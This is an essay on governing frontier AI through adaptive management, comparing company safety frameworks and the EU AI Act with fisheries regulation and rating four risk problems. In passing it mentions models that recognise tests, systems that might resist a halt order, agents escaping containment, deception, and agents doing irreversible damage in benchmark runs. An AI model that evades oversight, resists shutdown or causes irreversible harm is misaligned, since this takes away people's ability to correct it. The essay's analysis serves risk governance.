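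The European Union's AI Act goes furthest, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm) and to report serious incidents. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. Under the Act, the European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

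That makes the Commission the nearest equivalent to the New Zealand council that could refuse each increase in fish feed. But the council decided before each increase, whereas the Commission would normally act on a model that is already on the market. Withdrawing a model from Europe also doesn't stop its developer from using it internally to build the next one.

### Flexible rules or binding ones

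The companies have two arguments for keeping their rules flexible. Anthropic's main argument is that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development.

Another argument against binding rules is that nobody knows enough to write good ones in advance. Tests specified beforehand may miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and the best tests change often. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite says that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. The employee also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for people having believed it was "binding [itself] to the mast".

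OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case for public policy. OpenAI wants governments to establish widely agreed safeguards now, learn from experience, and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow.

Adaptive managers should have some sympathy with this, since their slower loop exists to revise the rules, but the Interior Department's guides warn against revising them too often. Anthropic amended its policy four times between its February and August risk reports. Most of the amendments were small, but Anthropic was still changing the rules more often than it published its main reports on how well they worked.

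Critics object that a rule is useless if a company can rewrite it once it becomes burdensome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Some have concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. Critics also ask why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic considers impossible.

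The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The companies are right that tests and thresholds have to change as people learn, but that doesn't mean a company should also be free to change what happens when a model fails. Under the New Zealand regime, the salmon company gathered the data but couldn't raise its own feed limit or exempt itself from a cut. An AI developer could similarly keep control of its tests but need outside approval for any change that weakened its response to a bad result.

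Such an arrangement would still leave a careful company exposed to careless rivals, but the companies say they would accept rules that bind everyone. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge whether all relevant developers' safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *AI policy window* supports international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

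OpenAI's latest proposal would have developers show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each in a series of agreed capability limits. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the company has not yet specified the limit or what a model must do to pass. Developers would have to agree on both before a failed check could oblige any of them to stop.

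## Four AI problems put through the whole list

An agreed limit on capabilities would do little about a chatbot that flatters its users, and a better test for flattery would do little about weights that anyone can download. Frontier AI is several management problems at once, and they don't all meet the same conditions. Gregory and colleagues had this difficulty with environmental problems, so they rated four cases separately on a three-step scale: not difficult, an acceptable challenge or a significant challenge. Their scale also works for these AI problems:

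- a fault of manner in a hosted chatbot, such as flattery;
- people misusing a hosted model for cyberattacks;
- the release of an open-weight model about as capable as the best hosted ones;
- loss of control over a system more capable than the people overseeing it.

The developer is the manager in each case. For loss of control, governments share that role because no company could handle the problem alone. The ratings below are judgments, and a reader could reasonably move several of them by a step.

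| Condition | Chatbot's manner | Misuse for cyberattacks | Open-weight release | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible uncertainty | Not difficult: trials can measure how often the fault occurs | Acceptable: logs show what attackers try, but attackers change their methods | Acceptable: tests measure the model's skills, but not what strangers will add by further training | Significant: rival hypotheses predict the same good behaviour from today's models |
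| Timely monitoring | Not difficult: users complain within days | Acceptable: the developer can see every request, but a filter can fail unnoticed | Significant: the developer can't watch copies on other people's computers | Significant: models suspect tests, and the first clear sign may come too late |
| Reversibility | Not difficult: the developer can restore the old version in about a day | Acceptable: it can cut off an attacker but can't undo a break-in | Significant: nobody can recall the weights | Significant: there may be nobody left to try again |
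| Controllability | Not difficult: the developer trains the model and runs it | Acceptable: attackers can switch to open-weight models, but these are months behind | Significant: the developer's influence ends when it publishes | Significant: several developers are near the frontier, and the system might resist |
| Room to experiment | Not difficult: random groups of users can get different versions | Acceptable: simulated networks can stand in for real ones | Acceptable: the developer can host the model first and attack its own safeguards | Acceptable: developers can stage escapes, but only with weaker models |
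| Agreed objectives | Acceptable: some users prefer a warmer model | Not difficult: hardly anyone wants more break-ins | Significant: people disagree about how much openness is worth | Significant: nearly everyone wants to avoid it, but they would accept very different risks |
| Institutions bound to act | Acceptable: complaints push the company to act, but few rules make it | Acceptable: safety frameworks require safeguards, but the company judges them | Significant: after publication, nobody has the means to correct a mistake | Significant: companies can rewrite their own triggers |

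The ratings don't add up to a score, because meeting some conditions can't make up for failing certain others. For example, a developer that tests an open-weight model thoroughly before release still can't change the copies people have downloaded.

### Ratings that could change

The chatbot's ratings are for a system that only talks. Many hosted models now also act for their users, and some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, are permanent. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports on 2,128 runs by nine models from six families. Models from every family did irreversible damage in some runs, but no task went wrong every time. The more capable models did damage on fewer tasks, with the number falling from seven of the twenty tasks to one. In an exploratory look at frontier models, that last task went wrong about half the time.

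A model that does damage in half its runs will pass a single test half the time, but it would pass five in a row only about 3 percent of the time, so a few repeats would probably expose it. A model that does damage in 1 percent of runs would pass five in a row about 95 percent of the time. *No Task Fails Every Time* therefore recommends a check on every run, at the moment the action would take effect. Without one, damage done by a hosted assistant would be hard to reverse too.

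The ratings for cyberattacks depend on how far open-weight models trail the best models at hacking. While they are six to seven months behind, a developer can keep the best tool from an attacker for about half a year by blocking them. If the gap closed, blocking would achieve much less, and controllability would become a significant challenge. The rating for objectives is also generous, because security teams need many of the same skills as attackers, and a filter strict enough to stop most attacks may hinder the people fixing vulnerabilities.

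A less capable open-weight model would get better ratings. The developer still couldn't take the model back, but could learn from a fairly harmless release before making the next one.

The most important dispute is over whether developers can reduce the uncertainty about loss of control. Christiano would probably call this an acceptable challenge, because he thinks researchers can study deception and other failures in weaker systems. Yudkowsky would say the most important faults won't appear in those systems. Recent evidence favours the harsher rating, because newer models more often identify situations as possible tests and some laboratory results have changed with model size. The controllability rating could improve if the American and Chinese governments agreed to limit computing power, since they could then slow nearly every developer near the frontier.

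### What to do when a condition fails

Gregory and colleagues suggest several ways to adapt the method to the problem, so a bad rating doesn't always mean managers should give up.

The passive form of adaptive management suits the problem of hosted-model misuse. The developer runs the filters it thinks best, records what it expects them to catch, and decides in advance which results will make it tighten them. It doesn't have to let some attackers through for comparison. But if attacks fall after the developer adds a filter, the attackers may have given up or moved to an open-weight model. The passive form doesn't help with an open-weight release because, like the active form, it requires a manager who can change course.

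**Try a smaller part of the problem.** OpenAI did this in August, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and used smaller ones to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also release some models to selected partners first. The results have to apply at full scale, though. A small training run is a good test of whether a research cluster keeps models off the internet, because the larger run will use the same barriers, but a poor test of what a more capable model would try to do.

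**Thresholds that stop the trial** work only if the warning comes early enough to prevent the harm. OpenAI now has separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, so it can stop at several points. No threshold can stop copies of published weights, and a sufficiently capable system might resist a halt order.

When the parties disagree about objectives, they can follow Lee's advice to agree on which questions to answer before using adaptive management. Supporters and critics of open weights, for example, could agree to count how many serious cyberattacks used open-weight models, even if they would draw different conclusions from the number.

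**Borrow knowledge.** Gregory and colleagues suggest using data from a comparable place, or asking experts for numerical estimates and recording where they differ. No earlier technology closely resembles an AI system more capable than its overseers, so for loss of control, developers would have to rely mostly on expert estimates, which vary widely.

Sometimes researchers can make the system itself easier to monitor. Tests often miss the rarest failures, but one method forecasts them from the most extreme test results. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tried it on eleven models, using toxic prompts and counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for every model. The researchers then fine-tuned models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, and the forecasts became much more accurate with little or no loss of safety or performance.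 The eleven models had at most 32 billion parameters, so this is still far from a solution for frontier systems.

### Four ways to manage without learning

If none of this is enough, managers can use another method. Williams and Brown list four, and think most of them can be appropriate in the right circumstances. Each has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Method | What managers do | AI counterpart |
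|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Act on anecdotes, with no clear goals and little monitoring | Fixing whatever users complain about most |
| Wait-and-see | Hold off and hope that natural variation teaches them enough | Keeping weights private and watching what happens to other developers' open models |
| Steady-state | Guess the best state of the system and correct every departure from it | Retraining a model whenever its refusal rate moves away from a fixed target |
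| State-specific | Choose actions from the system's current state, using models they assume are right | Matching safeguards to a model's capability level by a fixed table |

The last row describes a safety framework whose developer never checks whether the safeguards reduce the harm. The framework may still be useful, but the developer wouldn't learn from it whether its table was right.

Williams and Brown consider non-adaptive management reasonable when there is little uncertainty about what to do, when effective monitoring isn't possible, or when managers can't use the results to change their strategy. The open-weight release fits the last two conditions well. Even then, they advise keeping enough flexibility to change the strategy if the need becomes obvious. For open weights, that means deciding as late as possible, because the developer loses nearly all its flexibility once it publishes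 the weights.

### Uncertainty and control

Peterson, Cumming and Carpenter (2003), in *Scenario Planning*, drew a simpler chart for choosing a method. It has two axes: how uncertain managers are about the system and how far they can control it. Three of the four AI problems fit into a corner, with some qualifications:

| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to control | Optimal control | Adaptive management: the chatbot's manner |
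| Hard to control | Hedging | Scenario planning: open-weight release, loss of control |

Optimal control means calculating which action has the best expected result and taking it. *Considering Multiple Futures* (Rowland, Cross and Hartmann, 2014) gives the example of choosing how much fertilizer to put on a crop whose response is well known. Hedging means preparing for something one can't prevent, as a farmer does by insuring against hail. Both work best when managers have a good idea of the odds.

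*Adaptive management for a turbulent future* (Allen, Fontaine and colleagues, 2011) likewise reserves adaptive management for problems where uncertainty and controllability are both high. The chatbot problem fits this well at first, but it moves toward optimal control as the developer learns how often each version flatters people and how they respond.

Scenario planning is for managers who can neither predict nor steer the system. They start with a question, identify the outside forces that could affect the answer, and write three or four contrasting stories about the future. Then they check that the people in each story behave plausibly, and look for policies that would work in every story.

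Peterson and colleagues' best-known example is the oil company Shell. In 1970 oil was cheap, and the market expected it to stay cheap. Shell's planners noticed that exporting countries would eventually gain more by leaving oil in the ground than by selling it, so they wrote a scenario in which those countries limited production. Shell made its refining and shipping more efficient, and when prices rose it adapted much faster than its competitors. The example is a good illustration but weak evidence, because companies that wrote scenarios and did badly anyway are rarely written about.

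Planners could consider three scenarios for open-weight models: they stay about six months behind the frontier in hacking, they catch up, or governments stop companies from publishing the most capable ones. Sending software fixes to users faster would help in all three. Relying on leading developers' filters to stop attackers would fail badly if open-weight models caught up. Planners can see that faster fixes are the safer policy without knowing which scenario is most likely.

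An open-weight release would be in a different corner for the people who have to defend against it. A hospital can't prevent one, but it can be fairly sure that open-weight models will keep getting better at hacking, so it has good reason to hedge now by updating old software and keeping backups offline. The developer has complete control until it publishes, but is much less sure what attackers will do with the model afterwards.

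Loss of control belongs under scenario planning partly because research may not resolve the uncertainty in time. Researchers might eventually find out how more capable systems behave and how to align them. But Rowland and colleagues point out that even reducible uncertainty is essentially irreducible if nobody can resolve it before the decision. If the research needs five years and a developer will take its next step in five months, the developer should plan as though the question will still be open.

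The misuse of hosted models falls between adaptive management and scenario planning. *Iterative scenarios for social-ecological systems* (Herrmann, Schwarz and colleagues, 2021) develops a hybrid of the two for such cases. Its example is Cleveland, Ohio, where storms overloaded the old sewers and sent untreated sewage into local waters. Managers began with an active adaptive program that tested rain gardens on vacant lots. Then more partners joined, with goals such as green space and habitat for pollinators. The managers could still learn how well a garden absorbed water, but they no longer knew which results people would want.

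In the hybrid, managers write several possible futures, turn them into designs they can test side by side, choose the most desirable design based on the results and any changes in circumstances, and then repeat the process. An AI company could compare filters on its own servers while planning for several futures in which attackers have better open-weight models. It would learn about the filters from its logs and revise the scenarios whenever an important open-weight model came out.

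Scenario planning has its own weaknesses. Herrmann and colleagues object that it has no built-in way of learning, and Peterson and colleagues warn that participants often can't see their own assumptions. Experts may also do no better than anyone else on questions outside everyone's experience, such as those about a system more capable than its overseers.

The chart also covers only two of the seven conditions. If governments gained firm control over all frontier training, loss of control would move into the chart's adaptive management corner, although a failure would be just as permanent. The chart helps in finding alternatives, but a manager still needs to check all seven conditions before choosing adaptive management.

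### What a failed condition proves

If a condition fails, managers can't count on learning in time to correct their mistakes. That doesn't prove that stopping is better, because doing nothing can also be risky, as the Interior Department's guide and Walters point out.

The earlier arithmetic about second tries shows how these two points fit together. Over two rounds, an action that was probably good but might lose L a round was worth 18 − 0.1L to a manager who could stop after a bad first round, and 18 − 0.2L to one who couldn't. Holding back was worth 0, but it might be worth −5 if people went without something they needed, or if a more careless rival went ahead.

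| Loss in a bad round (L) | Act, able to stop | Act, unable to stop | Hold back, free | Hold back, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| 200 | −2 | −22 | 0 | −5 |

When L is 100, a manager who can't correct mistakes should hold back if doing so gives up nothing, and act if holding back gives up a lot. When L is 200, the same manager should hold back either way. When the condition fails, the benefit of learning drops out of the calculation. That can change the decision, but the decision still depends on the other numbers.

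Gregory and colleagues make a similar point about an endangered species. If the species is likely to die out anyway, an experiment with an uncertain outcome may be the safer choice. This argument applies fairly well to misuse for cyberattacks, because capable open-weight models already exist and defenders are in danger whether or not one company holds back its next model. It applies less well to loss of control, where most of the danger comes from building the system. A developer can still argue that somebody else will build it, but that argument depends on what rivals will do, and on whether they would also stop if asked.

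### The case for continuing in steps

The main argument for continuing is that people wouldn't learn faster any other way. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by experimenting on models, and OpenAI learned how weak its containment was when its agents got out. Theory had anticipated the general danger in both cases, but not the specific problems that people needed to fix. Kolt and colleagues argue that adaptive governance needs up-to-date information about AI systems, and policymakers can't get much of it from models nobody has built.

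The resource literature supports this argument up to a point. Allen and colleagues want managers to build learning into their decisions whenever possible, even though they think the full method suits only some problems. Williams and Brown point out that people notice the cost of monitoring and meetings but often overlook that failing to learn slows improvement and increases exposure to surprises. Gregory and colleagues warn that if managers treat complexity as a blanket reason to avoid experiments, much of the uncertainty will stay hidden from decision makers.

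A company that releases ten models a year will learn more than one that releases two, but it will also take more risks. A developer can delay its next model and keep learning from the ones it already has, as OpenAI did with its smaller training runs. To justify the next model, the company needs to show that it would learn something it couldn't learn from existing models, and learn it in time to use it.

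### The case for holding back

People who want to hold back worry most about false confidence. A developer that knows it is gambling will probably be careful, but one that believes it will catch its mistakes may take bigger risks and spend less on other protections, such as helping software companies fix their security holes. *Pathology and failure in the design and implementation of adaptive management* (Allen and Gunderson, 2011) describes nine ways that programs go wrong and warns against misusing the concept for problems it doesn't fit. The risk of misuse is greater in AI because the term "iterative deployment" makes any series of releases sound like a method.

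The evidence can also be falsely reassuring, as with forecasts of rare failures and single clean test runs. More releases would give a developer more such results, which it could easily mistake for stronger evidence.

However, waiting until someone proves that the next step is safe can also create false confidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety about unpredictable, high-impact failures. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A pause that ended once someone wrote a convincing safety case would be little better than no pause.

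Holding back would also work better if several developers did it together. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September Sam Altman discussed with staff a possible voluntary pause alongside rival companies, but that it might be hard to get them to agree. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thinks it needn't pause while its safeguards hold. That rule is reasonable for a risk that people can measure. For loss of control, the rule works only if Anthropic notices in time that the safeguards have stopped working, and that condition is in doubt.

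I think the case for continuing is strong for the chatbot and fairly strong for hosted models that attackers might misuse, because developers can see most of the failures and act on them. For highly capable open-weight models, holding back is better at least until defenders have time to prepare, since the developer can still publish the weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out.

For loss of control, the answer depends mostly on whether the gradual or the threshold hypothesis about misbehaviour is right. A long pause would delay useful evidence if the gradual hypothesis is right, but might prevent a disaster if the threshold hypothesis is. Developers should therefore spend any pause on research that could tell the two apart, such as work on detecting deception without relying on a model's behaviour in tests. Better network security is worth having in either case, but a pause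 spent only on that would leave developers just as unsure what to do next.
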